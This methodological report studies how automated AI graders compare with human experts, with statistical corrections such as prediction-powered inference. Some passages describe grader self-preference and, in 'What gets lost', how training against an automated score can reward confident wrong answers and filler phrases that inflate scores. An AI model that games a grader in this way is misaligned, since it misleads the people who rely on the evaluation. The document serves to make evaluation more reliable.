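Graders also have biases. *DesignTaste* (2026), a test of visual design by AI models, cites a 2023 analysis of position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference. A grader with position bias favours, for example, whichever answer comes first. Verbosity bias favours longer answers, and self-preference favours text written by the grader's own model.

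Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because an organizer can run every comparison twice with the answers swapped. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research proposals written by four models, does this with 1,200 pairs, for 2,400 verdicts. It reports pairs whose verdict changes with the order separately, and they don't affect the ranking. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is barred from competing, so it can't favour its own proposals. It could still favour a closely related model, or any model with a similar writing style. Swapping the order also doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, because the answers stay the same length.

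### What researchers use

Most researchers still use the older scores. Yang and colleagues found that about 95 percent of papers on text generation reported some automatic metric. More than 80 percent of machine translation papers used BLEU, and only 26 percent had people evaluate the output. BLEU is still used partly because many older datasets have a single reference answer for each item, and counting shared words is the quickest way to use that answer.

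Readers often can't tell what the scores are supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues had two annotators check 50 papers by hand. Depending on the annotator, only 21 to 36 percent of the mentions of a metric included the quality it stood for, such as fluency or accuracy.

In 2025, nearly half of the papers used automated graders, but only 16 percent reported checking them against people. Over the whole period, 679 papers used a grader and 254 of them reported this check. Another 179 had both human and automated verdicts but didn't compare them, although in about three quarters of these papers the two sets of verdicts shared at least one criterion.

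Where researchers did compare automated graders' scores with people's, agreement depended on the criterion. Correlations were moderately high for overall quality, but the median was about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. Agreement was also poor on how useful an output was for its task. These figures come from 70 papers and may overstate agreement, since researchers whose grader did badly have less reason to publish the comparison.

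In the survey, papers with an automated grader were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, after adjusting for year, task and conference. Some researchers evidently use both, so the survey gives less support to the idea that automated graders are replacing human evaluators.

### Criteria written once and applied many times

With a rubric, experts only have to write the grading criteria once, and a model can then apply them to any number of answers. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

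HealthBench deducts points when an answer includes an error, while HelpBench gives credit for leaving the error out. A blank answer therefore gets about zero in HealthBench, compared with 38 percent in HelpBench.

GPT-4.1 grades each answer against the criteria. If a physician needed 30 seconds for each of the 48,562 verdicts, grading a single model would take about 400 hours. At $170 an hour, the median pay physicians report for AI work, that would cost about $69,000. Grading another model with GPT-4.1 costs only the computing.

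To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met certain criteria and compared their verdicts with the grader's. It measured agreement by averaging two F1 scores, one for criteria that an answer met and one for those it didn't. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 as the grader, while guessing would give about 0.5 at best. OpenAI also scored each physician against the other physicians in the same way, and GPT-4.1 beat the average physician in five of the seven themes.

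This shows that the grader judges whether an answer meets a criterion about as well as a typical physician, and that physicians don't agree very well with each other on these judgments. But the comparison used only 34 criteria, which groups of physicians had agreed on and which recur across many conversations. The tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations weren't tested this way. Some of those are probably easier to grade, because "mentions that the dose is 5 mg" leaves less to interpretation than a general criterion on whether an answer is suitably cautious. Others may depend on medical knowledge that the physician who wrote them took for granted.

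The comparison also doesn't test the criteria themselves. If the physician who wrote a rubric forgot an important side effect, the physicians and GPT-4.1 could agree on every listed item and still pass an answer that omits that side effect.

### GDPval, with people and with a grader

GDPval starts from finished work products instead of criteria. Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy, and published 220 of them. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the products include spreadsheets, slides, designs and videos as well as text.

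Every model produced three pieces of work for each of the 220 tasks. Three experts from the relevant occupation then compared each piece with one by a human professional, without knowing which was which, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first comparison for a task took 109 minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in 2025, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons.

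Blinding worked only partly. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the contents unchanged, so some experts may have guessed which model they were reading. OpenAI's models used many long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

They also built an automated grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. For each piece of work, a verdict counts as 1 if it favours the model, 0 if it favours the human and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between an expert's verdict *H* and the grader's verdict *A* is

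agreement = 1 − |H − A|

averaged over all the pieces. Two experts agreed 70.8 percent of the time, and an expert and the grader 65.7 percent. The figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably, some because they needed internet access and others because they needed a programming language other than Python. It also had trouble with missing fonts and with sounds other than speech.

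### What a five-point gap can hide

Tossing a coin for each pair would give exactly 50 percent agreement under this formula. Experts scored 20.8 points above that and the grader 15.7, so the grader's five-point shortfall is about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance.

The experts' own mistakes also make the gap look smaller. If every pair has a right answer, there are no ties, and everyone errs independently, two experts who are each right with probability *e* agree with probability e² + (1 − e)². An agreement rate of 70.8 percent then means that each expert is right 82 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, the grader is right 74 percent of the time, so the gap is eight points rather than five. Real experts probably share some of their mistakes, so these figures are only rough.

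The direction of a grader's mistakes matters more than their number. For example, experts might prefer the model in 50 of 100 pairs, and a grader might disagree with them on 34 of the 100.

| Disagreements that favour the model | Disagreements that favour the human | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | 50% |
| 24 | 10 | 64% |
| 34 | 0 | 84% |

Agreement is 66 percent in every row. If the grader's mistakes cancel out, it gets the ranking right after enough comparisons, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did. If the mistakes tend to favor one side, more comparisons make the result more precise but don't correct it.

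There is some reason to suspect that GDPval's grader, itself an OpenAI model, is biased. It agreed less well with the experts on work by OpenAI's strong models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own answers. But lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader scored those models too high or too low. To determine that, readers would need to compare each model's win rate according to the grader with its win rate according to the experts.

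Agreement can also be high because the pairs are easy to judge. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5 percent of the time. A grader that always chose the human, without opening the files, would agree with the experts on up to 87.5 percent of those comparisons, depending on how many were ties. Patwardhan and colleagues report that both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models. Organizers mostly want to compare strong models, where the pairs are closer and the graders are less reliable.

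Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts as the main method and call the grader experimental. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test that used a fixed standard instead of comparing two pieces of work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and assessed whether the results met the standard it expects of its employees. No model met it, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A win rate doesn't show whether a model meets such a standard, because a model can rank first and still fall short of it.

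### Judging research proposals

Automated graders do worst where nobody can write down what a good answer must contain. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60 percent of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher.

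Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each research question. Four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues from the other pair only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. After the discussions, the figure was 68 percent when counting only strong preferences, and 77 percent when counting only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart.

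People therefore found the choice fairly clear on the 92 pairs, but the models still did badly. On ordinary pairs, researchers working alone might not beat 60 percent either.

The comparison favors the models in one way, because they saw both proposals side by side, while the 77 percent figure simulates giving each proposal to a different researcher and comparing the scores. On the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. But the models, unlike the researchers, had no discussion stage, and a commenter on a post about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The same commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

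With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. A model that guessed would reach 60 percent about 4 percent of the time, and since Baig and colleagues tested many models, the top score might be luck. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so skill on those tests doesn't seem to carry over to this task.

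Some of the failure may be systematic. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69 percent of the time. If those 74 are part of the 92, the model got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A researcher is more likely to ask whether the project would work. Self-preference can't explain any of this, since the same model wrote all the proposals.

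### Fitting a score to people's verdicts

Organizers who have a few dozen human verdicts but no rubric can use software to look for the criteria. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. A language model reads the task and the human feedback and writes 17 graders, most of them with a single criterion or a rubric.
2. The program adds 48 existing metrics, including ones of the BLEU type, and picks the 30 that seem most relevant.
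3. A regression weights the 30 by how well they predict the human verdicts and keeps the best five.
4. The program writes a report with the weights, so that a person can see what the score rewards.

Ryan and colleagues fit the regression with partial least squares, which finds the single weighted combination of metrics that varies most closely with the human verdicts. An ordinary regression would be unreliable with 30 overlapping metrics and fewer than 100 verdicts.

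The measure of success is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of outputs that the score orders the same way people do, minus the share it orders the opposite way. The table shows results with the model Qwen3-32B. The plain grader got the same instructions as the human raters.

| Task | Human verdict | Plain grader | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 1 to 100 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
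| Chatbot answers | 1 to 5 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | Accepted or rejected | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 1 to 5 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

Ryan and colleagues report that the largest gain over a plain grader was 33.4 percent, for product descriptions, but the figures in the table imply 40 percent. The size of the gain is uncertain because the plain grader's result on product descriptions varied by about ±0.13 between runs. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Qwen, AutoMetrics scored −0.034 on the travel plans, while a plain grader scored 0.199.

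All these correlations are low. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.316 means the score puts 66 percent of pairs in the same order as people do, and the plain grader's 0.294 means 65 percent. Such a score is too unreliable for deciding which of two answers to send to a patient. It could still show which of two systems is better on average, as long as its errors don't favour one of them.

The results levelled off at about 80 verdicts, so an organizer needs relatively few but can't improve the score much by collecting more. A score built with one model works less well when another model runs it, so Ryan and colleagues advise rebuilding it when a better model comes out.

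AutoMetrics did much better at detecting outputs that a language model had deliberately made worse. It gave the damaged version a lower score in 81.0 to 97.8 percent of cases, depending on the task. Detecting a damaged travel plan is evidently easier than predicting which of two undamaged plans a traveller would like.

### Planted errors

Planted errors can also show how closely a score tracks how wrong an answer is. Gharsallah and colleagues used their sets of five increasingly wrong answers to test six models that scored whole answers and three programs that checked answers claim by claim. All nine had the correct answer for comparison. The table shows how strongly errors and scores were related, with the minus signs omitted.

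| Method | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the whole answer | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Checking claim by claim | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.87 |

Tau depends only on the order of the scores, while the Pearson correlation also depends on how evenly they drop from one version to the next. A grader that gave the five versions 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 and 2 would have a tau of 1 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.73. It would be nearly useless for spotting a moderately wrong answer, because three rounds of errors would lower the answer's score by only 0.3 points.

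The score from one of the claim checkers, which used GPT-4o-mini, fell steadily from about 1 to 0.2 as the errors increased, consistent with about a fifth of the facts remaining correct in the worst version. The scores from Prometheus 2, a model specially trained to apply rubrics, hardly tracked the errors. Model size mattered less than method. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had the same Pearson correlation as Llama 3.3, with 70 billion.

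The study and the tests it reviews use models from 2025 and earlier. In one of those tests, from 2024, graders missed the drop in quality in more than half of 2,400 answers with planted errors. In another, many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than chance at choosing the correct answer to a hard question. Current graders should find many more of these errors, especially in mathematics and code. But stronger graders usually have to judge answers from stronger models, whose errors are harder to find.

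### The case for automation

A developer can run an automated grader every night and learn within a day that a change has made a model's answers worse. Expert review would cost too much to repeat after every small change. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model, for example, would cost about $198,000 if each took an hour and experts were paid $100 an hour.

Metrics based on word counts, such as BLEU, also give the same text the same score every time. The translation annotators who repeated their work after two months were less consistent. Automated graders vary somewhat from run to run, but fatigue doesn't affect them, and an organizer can run them several times and take the median.

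Software can also read every answer. A one-point margin of error requires 9,600 answers, which would cost $2.4 million for experts to review. A margin that small is useful only if the software's grading mistakes cancel out.

Hurried reviewers are a weak baseline for judging automated graders. SAFE was right in most of its disagreements with crowd workers, and HealthBench's grader did better than the average physician on most themes. In the study of assertive answers, crowd workers with a few minutes for each pair missed most of the factual errors. For this kind of fact-checking, when the program can look up sources, an organizer would do better to spend the money on a good claim checker than on crowd workers.

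### What gets lost

A grader with a rubric tends to reject good answers that the rubric's author didn't think of. It would give a low score to the watering-can answer and to a valid petunia plan that wasn't on the list. The organizer could tell the grader to accept anything that would work, but then the verdict would depend on the model's knowledge of irrigation instead of the expert's.

Automated scores also tend to hide a fatal error among harmless ones. Human comparisons have the same problem if they record only who won. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional and asked other experts how bad its work was. Almost half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and 23 percent said the model's work was better. But about 29 percent called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent that called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong,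 such as a wrong diagnosis. The win rate counts a wrong diagnosis and a slightly dull report as one loss each.

Automated scoring can replace experts' verdicts more easily than their reasons. GDPval's experts had to justify their choices in detail, and the researchers learned from these justifications that GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting and Claude mainly because it didn't follow instructions. A developer couldn't learn this from a BERTScore of 0.96. Automated graders can also write reasons, which are often useful for finding mistakes in an answer. But a grader that changes its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped will usually give a plausible reason both times, without mentioning the order.

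Finally, training a model to get high automated scores can reinforce the errors that the grader misses. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, and the grader gives full marks to ten excellent ones and to ten that are wrong but sound confident. The ten wrong answers would barely affect the average score. But if training then rewards the answers with full marks, half of the rewarded answers would be wrong, and the next version would produce more like them. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a study in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores given by two small fact-checking models. Large models with a grading prompt were less affected.

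Training against an automated score can work. Ryan and colleagues used AutoMetrics to improve the instructions of an AI agent that serves airline customers. A program can check the results of the agent's tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 60 to 72 percent, compared with 68 percent when they used the true results. With 25 test tasks, that difference is a single task, so the two methods did about equally well. But the tuning was light, at about 2,000 attempts, and the metrics came from true results on similar tasks.

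Human reviewers can be fooled too, as the padded conference reviews showed, but a model has far fewer chances during training to learn what fools them. An organizer should therefore avoid testing a model with the grader that helped train it, or with a closely related one. This is difficult when developers don't disclose which graders they used.

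## Testing and correcting an automated grader with expert labels

An organizer who has 5,000 outputs to score and can afford only 200 expert verdicts will probably use an automated grader for most of the outputs. The experts' time is then best spent checking the grader. They mark a random sample of the outputs, and the organizer uses the differences between their verdicts and the grader's to correct the grader's overall score.

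### Agreement and lean

At least two experts should mark each answer in the sample blind, including to the grader's verdict. The organizer can then measure how often the grader's verdicts match the experts', as well as the grader's lean, which is the difference between the share of answers it passes and the share the experts pass.

Both figures are necessary because a grader can agree with experts on most answers and still be biased. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that agrees with experts on 95 percent of answers can still score one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low. It could therefore rank two models in the wrong order even when their true pass rates are almost 10 points apart.

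In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the UK AI Security Institute tests models with sets of open-ended questions. An automated grader follows guidance that experts wrote for each question and marks each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, or records that the model declined to answer. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically mark 50 of its answers in each question set to check the grader. The Institute repeats this check because a grader that did well on a weaker model's answers may do badly on a stronger model's.

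For finished question sets, Krippendorff's alpha is typically between 0.75 and 0.90. If verdicts were pass or fail and split evenly, that would mean raw agreement of about 88 to 95 percent. To check whether the grader is more lenient or stricter than the experts, the Institute compares the proportion of answers each marks correct. When Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote, before February 2025, the Institute had found no sign that graders favoured their own model's answers.

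Fifty expert-labeled answers are enough to detect only a large bias in the grader, meaning that it is much more lenient or much stricter than the experts overall. If the grader and the experts disagree on a fifth of the answers, the margin of error on the estimated bias is about 12 percentage points with 50 answers and 6 with 200.

If agreement is poor, the organizer can change the grader's instructions. At the Institute, having the grader reason step by step and showing it examples of marked answers helped most. Grading each answer five times and taking the most common grade helped less. After such changes, the organizer needs expert verdicts on new answers to test the grader, because instructions adjusted to fit 50 answers will look better on those 50 than on others.

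### Finding the cause of disagreement

A low alpha doesn't show whether the grader is erratic or merely strict. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), also at the Institute, propose a regression that can tell these apart. It treats each score as the visible result of a number φ on a hidden continuous scale. One version, combining the terms they introduce, is

φ = β₀ + β(grader) + β(model) + β(question) + β(grader, model)

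The regression also estimates the cutpoints that divide the hidden scale into rubric scores, so the step from 5 to 6 can be larger than the step from 9 to 10. Organizers can add other terms to the regression, such as one for length.

| Term | What a large effect would mean |
|---|---|
| Grader | This grader is stricter or more lenient than the others on everything |
| Grader and model | It favours or penalizes one model's answers |
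| Grader and question | It marks certain questions differently from the other graders |
| Grader and length | It is unusually drawn to longer or shorter answers |

Suppose an automated grader scores every answer exactly two points lower than an expert does, and so ranks the answers identically. If the expert's scores have a standard deviation of one point, and alpha treats all the steps on the scale as equal, alpha is zero. An organizer who looked only at alpha might discard this grader, even though adding two points to its scores would correct it. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, alpha was below zero but rose substantially once they removed each grader's average tendency to score high or low. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how real graders behave.

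A grader's bias doesn't affect the ranking of models if it is the same for all of them, but it can if it varies between models. The regression's interaction term between grader and model estimates how much the bias varies. On GDPval, for instance, it could show whether the OpenAI grader scored OpenAI's models too high or too low. The regression also gives an uncertainty range for each effect. With only 50 answers these ranges will be wide, so it makes sense to start with few terms.

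### Comparing the grader with another expert

Experts disagree with each other, so the grader's agreement with them means little unless we also know how often the experts agree with each other. Researchers often make this comparison unfair by comparing the grader with the experts' combined verdict, but each expert with only one other expert at a time.

Suppose three experts and a grader are each right on 80 percent of pass-or-fail questions, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts will agree with each other 68 percent of the time. The experts' majority verdict is right 90 percent of the time, so the grader will agree with it 74 percent of the time. Comparing these two agreement rates makes the grader seem 6 points better than an expert, although it is equally accurate. A fairer comparison is with a fourth expert, who would also agree with the majority of the other three 74 percent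 of the time.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made this fairer comparison on three software tasks, including judging the messages programmers write to explain a code change. The best automated graders from the original studies did worse overall than a human rater compared with the rest of the panel. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better. On 45 to 50 percent of the messages, depending on the criterion, the human raters' scores were spread over at least two points on a five-point scale. GPT-4 had seemed better than people at judging how well these contested messages explained a change, but its advantage shrank under the fairer comparison.

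*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a yes-or-no test. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each answer, check whether the grader or the expert who was set aside agrees with more of the remaining experts. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of answers on which each of them wins.
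4. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the grader, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for every expert, and adjust the results for the number of tests.
6. Pass the grader if it beats at least half of the experts. With three experts, it has to beat two.

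Suppose three experts mark 100 answers, and the organizer sets the first expert aside. The grader matches the other two better on 15 answers, the first expert matches them better on 20, and they tie on 65. The grader's share is 80 percent and the expert's is 85 percent. The difference between them has a standard error of 0.059, so with an allowance of 0.2 the test statistic is

t = (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.059 = −2.5

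If the grader really fell short of this expert by the full allowance, a result this favourable to it would occur less than 1 percent of the time. That is enough for the grader to beat her, even after the adjustment for three tests. With an allowance of 0.1, t would be only −0.8, and the grader would fail to beat her. The grader did slightly worse than she did and passed because the test makes an allowance for its low cost, so passing doesn't show that it is as good as an expert.

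Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed with an allowance above 0.3 and nearly every one failed with an allowance below 0.05. They also suggest considering how much harm a wrong verdict could do, which would often justify a smaller allowance in medicine, although the expense of hiring doctors is a reason for a larger one.

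At least one of the six models, all from 2024, passed the test on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompt. But the results depended on what the models judged. On images of skin lesions, they passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. An organizer should therefore test the grader on each criterion separately.

A poor grader can pass the test when people give most outputs the same verdict. In one dataset, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89 percent of the time. A small Mistral model passed on this criterion, apparently because it also gave the top score to nearly everything. Fact-checking has the same problem when most claims are true. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare verdicts more weight. Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so an organizer should publish the annotators' qualifications and how well they agreed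 with each other.

The test requires the same experts to mark every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts for each item, replaces one with the grader's, and measures how alpha changes. The grader passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%. For example, if the experts' alpha is 0.60, alpha with the grader included must be reliably above 0.56.

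Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35 percent). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47 percent, but that somewhat overstates the improvement, because trying several prompts gives a grader several chances to pass by luck. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90. In most cases about 100 items were enough.

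One dataset, a set of photographs, has known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human annotator on it, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Most datasets don't allow such a check. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human verdicts can detect a bias that the people and the grader share. They also advise against using their test when human alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations a grader that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1.

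### Correcting the grader's score

A grader that passes these tests may still lean, but the organizer can correct for that. Suppose a grader passes 62 percent of 5,000 outputs. The grader and the experts also mark another 200, drawn at random from the same source:

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: pass** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Experts: fail** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
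| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The grader passes 60 percent of these 200 and the experts pass 50 percent, so the grader leans 10 points towards passing. The correction adds the average difference on the shared sample to the grader's rate on the large one:

corrected rate = 62% + (50% − 60%) = 52%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and showed that it needs no assumptions about how the grader works. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) had already proposed essentially the same correction for metrics such as ROUGE.

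The uncertainty comes partly from the 5,000 outputs but mostly from the 200, on which the grader and the experts differ 20 percent of the time. Using the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 5,000 + (0.20 − 0.10²) / 200) = 0.032

or 3.2 points. The experts' 200 verdicts alone would give a pass rate of 50 percent with a standard error of 3.5 points, and it would take about 250 expert verdicts to bring that down to 3.2. So the grader's 5,000 verdicts add about as much information as 50 expert ones. The uncorrected 62 percent would have a standard error of only 0.7 points, although it is probably about 10 points too high.

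The organizer can do better by giving the grader less weight:

tuned rate = 50% + w × (62% − 60%)

With w = 1 this is the correction above, and with w = 0 it ignores the grader. The best weight is the covariance between the two sets of verdicts, divided by the variance of the grader's, with a small adjustment for the sizes of the samples:

w = (0.45 − 0.50 × 0.60) / ((1 + 200/5,000) × 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.60

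The 0.45 is the share of outputs that both the grader and the experts pass. The tuned rate is 51.2 percent, with a standard error of 2.8 points. With the grader's help, the 200 expert verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 313 would alone. At $250 an answer, as in the worked case on costs, the extra 113 would have cost about $28,000. A bad grader given full weight can make the estimate less precise than the experts' verdicts alone, and *PPI++* (2023) shows how to tune the weight to prevent this.

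The correction works only if the shared sample is random and separate from any answers the organizer used to adjust the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the method's guarantees depend on this kind of independence. Each model also needs its own shared sample, since the grader's bias may differ between models.

An organizer who can't collect new verdicts for every model might use the grader's error rates instead. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this method. In the table, the grader passes 90 percent of the outputs that the experts pass and 30 percent of those they fail. If the true pass rate is x, the grader should pass 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) of the outputs. Setting that equal to 0.62 gives a true rate of 53 percent. This method can still work if the new outputs are better or worse on average than the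 old ones, as long as the two error rates stay the same. A new model could easily change them, for instance by making subtler mistakes.

Experts sometimes judge smaller units than the score covers. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to search engines, where people judge single documents but each score covers a whole query. A similar problem arises when experts check individual claims but the score is for the whole answer. Treating claims from the same answer as independent would usually make the result look more precise than it is.

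### Why the saving is limited

Having the grader mark more outputs soon stops helping. Even with an unlimited number, the 200 expert verdicts in the example would be worth only 320, because the correction still depends on 200 comparisons. For *n* expert verdicts, the ceiling is

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. In the example ρ² is 0.375. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat this for pass-or-fail scores on random samples, unless it uses additional information about the outputs.

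Dorner and colleagues also show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the model passes, so the grader can at most halve the number of expert verdicts needed. They consider this condition typical of tests of the newest models, which may be better at a task than the grader is at judging it.

Suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the grader agrees with the experts on 90 of them. Someone who passed every answer without reading it would agree just as often. The grader's ten mistakes could include all ten bad answers or none of them, so its usefulness depends on which mistakes it makes.

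| The grader's ten mistakes | Answers it fails | Bad answers among them | Most that 200 expert verdicts can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bad answers passed | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Five bad answers passed, five good ones failed | 10 | 5 | 249 |
| Ten good answers failed | 20 | 10 | 360 |

Even in the best case, half of the answers the grader fails are good. As models improve and give fewer bad answers, the best case approaches a doubling but never exceeds it.

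Swapping "pass" and "fail" doesn't change the algebra, so the limit also applies to a very hard test if the grader's agreement is no higher than the failure rate. It therefore covers any grader that is right at least half the time but does no better than always giving the more common verdict.

The limit does not apply to the 5,000 outputs in the example, because agreement is 80 percent and the pass rate is 50 percent, but the gain is still less than double. If half of the outputs are good and the grader's mistakes are balanced, doubling the value of the expert verdicts takes about 85 percent agreement. With 95 percent agreement, 200 verdicts could be worth more than 1,000. With the 60 percent that the best model reached on *TASTE*, they would be worth 208.

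Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the grader gave a probability instead of a verdict, the gain also slightly exceeded two for a model somewhat weaker than the grader. Graders have improved since, but so have the models they judge, and the limit depends only on how the two compare.

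A grader can exceed the limit when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, checking a dose against a prescription is easier than choosing the right treatment. Organizers can also save more when they test small, cheap models, which many companies use. Dorner and colleagues find that when a grader makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, each expert verdict can be as useful as up to four verdicts without the grader.

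Inconsistency among experts also limits the saving. Chaganty and colleagues reduced costs by only 7 to 13 percent, partly because the metrics available in 2018 were poor. But they estimated that even with a perfect metric, one human judgment would have been only as informative as about three without it, because people's ratings of the same text varied. When they asked people to correct a summary instead of rating it, this variation fell to about a third. Clearer instructions for experts can therefore make an automated grader more useful.

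### Choosing which answers experts read

When the aim is to fix individual answers before anyone uses them, it makes sense to send experts only the answers on which the grader is uncertain, such as those that get different verdicts when graded several times. This is a poor way to estimate a pass rate, because nobody checks the answers that the grader gets wrong with high confidence.

Suppose the grader in the example is confident about 70 percent of the outputs. Its pass rate is 4 points too high on those and 24 points too high on the doubtful 30 percent, so the average error is still 10 points. If experts mark 200 doubtful outputs and the organizer accepts the grader's verdicts on the rest, the corrected rate is 54.8 percent instead of 52. The standard error would be only about 1.5 points, so the result would look more precise than before while being nearly 3 points too high.

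The organizer can avoid this by sampling from both groups. If the grader and the experts differ on 8 percent of the confident outputs and 48 percent of the doubtful ones, the best split of the 200 verdicts is about 100 from each group. The organizer then weights each group by its share of all the outputs:

lean = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24 = 10 points

The standard error falls from 3.2 to about 2.9 points, roughly the same improvement as from tuning the grader's weight. Without the weights, the average lean would be 14 points and the corrected rate would be 48 percent.

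*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that dividing expert verdicts between types of response can narrow the uncertainty. Savings are still limited, though, because the best possible gain for each type depends on how well the grader and the experts agree on responses of that type. In Dorner and colleagues' tests of strong models, adding a grader's verdicts to a sample divided this way rarely did more than double the value of the expert verdicts.

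A grader that can decline to judge creates a similar problem. Dorner and colleagues warn that declining can bias a comparison if how often the grader does it is related to how well the model being graded performs. For example, if a grader declines to judge most of one model's bad answers, that model's average over the remaining answers will be too high.

### Giving experts AI help

An AI model can help experts mark more answers, or mark them better, by finding evidence or suggesting a verdict. Recent evidence is mostly encouraging about quality but less so about time. Specialists in *DeepFact* became much more accurate with such help. In the 2025 study of translation errors, correcting a machine's marks improved quality but saved little time.

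Neither result rules out deference, because a reviewer who accepted everything a mostly correct program suggested would also become more accurate. An organizer could have some reviewers take a second look without AI, to separate the effect of the AI's help from the effect of rechecking.

When experts defer to an automated grader, the harm is particularly great if their verdicts are used to correct that grader. In the example, the grader and the experts disagree on 40 of the 200 shared outputs. Suppose the experts see the grader's verdicts and adopt them in half of the disagreements in each direction.

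| | Experts mark blind | Experts give in on half |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the grader | 80% | 90% |
| Experts' pass rate | 50% | 55% |
| Corrected pass rate | 52% | 57% |
| Standard error | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |

If the blind verdicts were right, deference moved the result 5 points in the wrong direction, even though agreement is higher and the standard error is smaller. An organizer who saw only the second column would have no reason to suspect an error.

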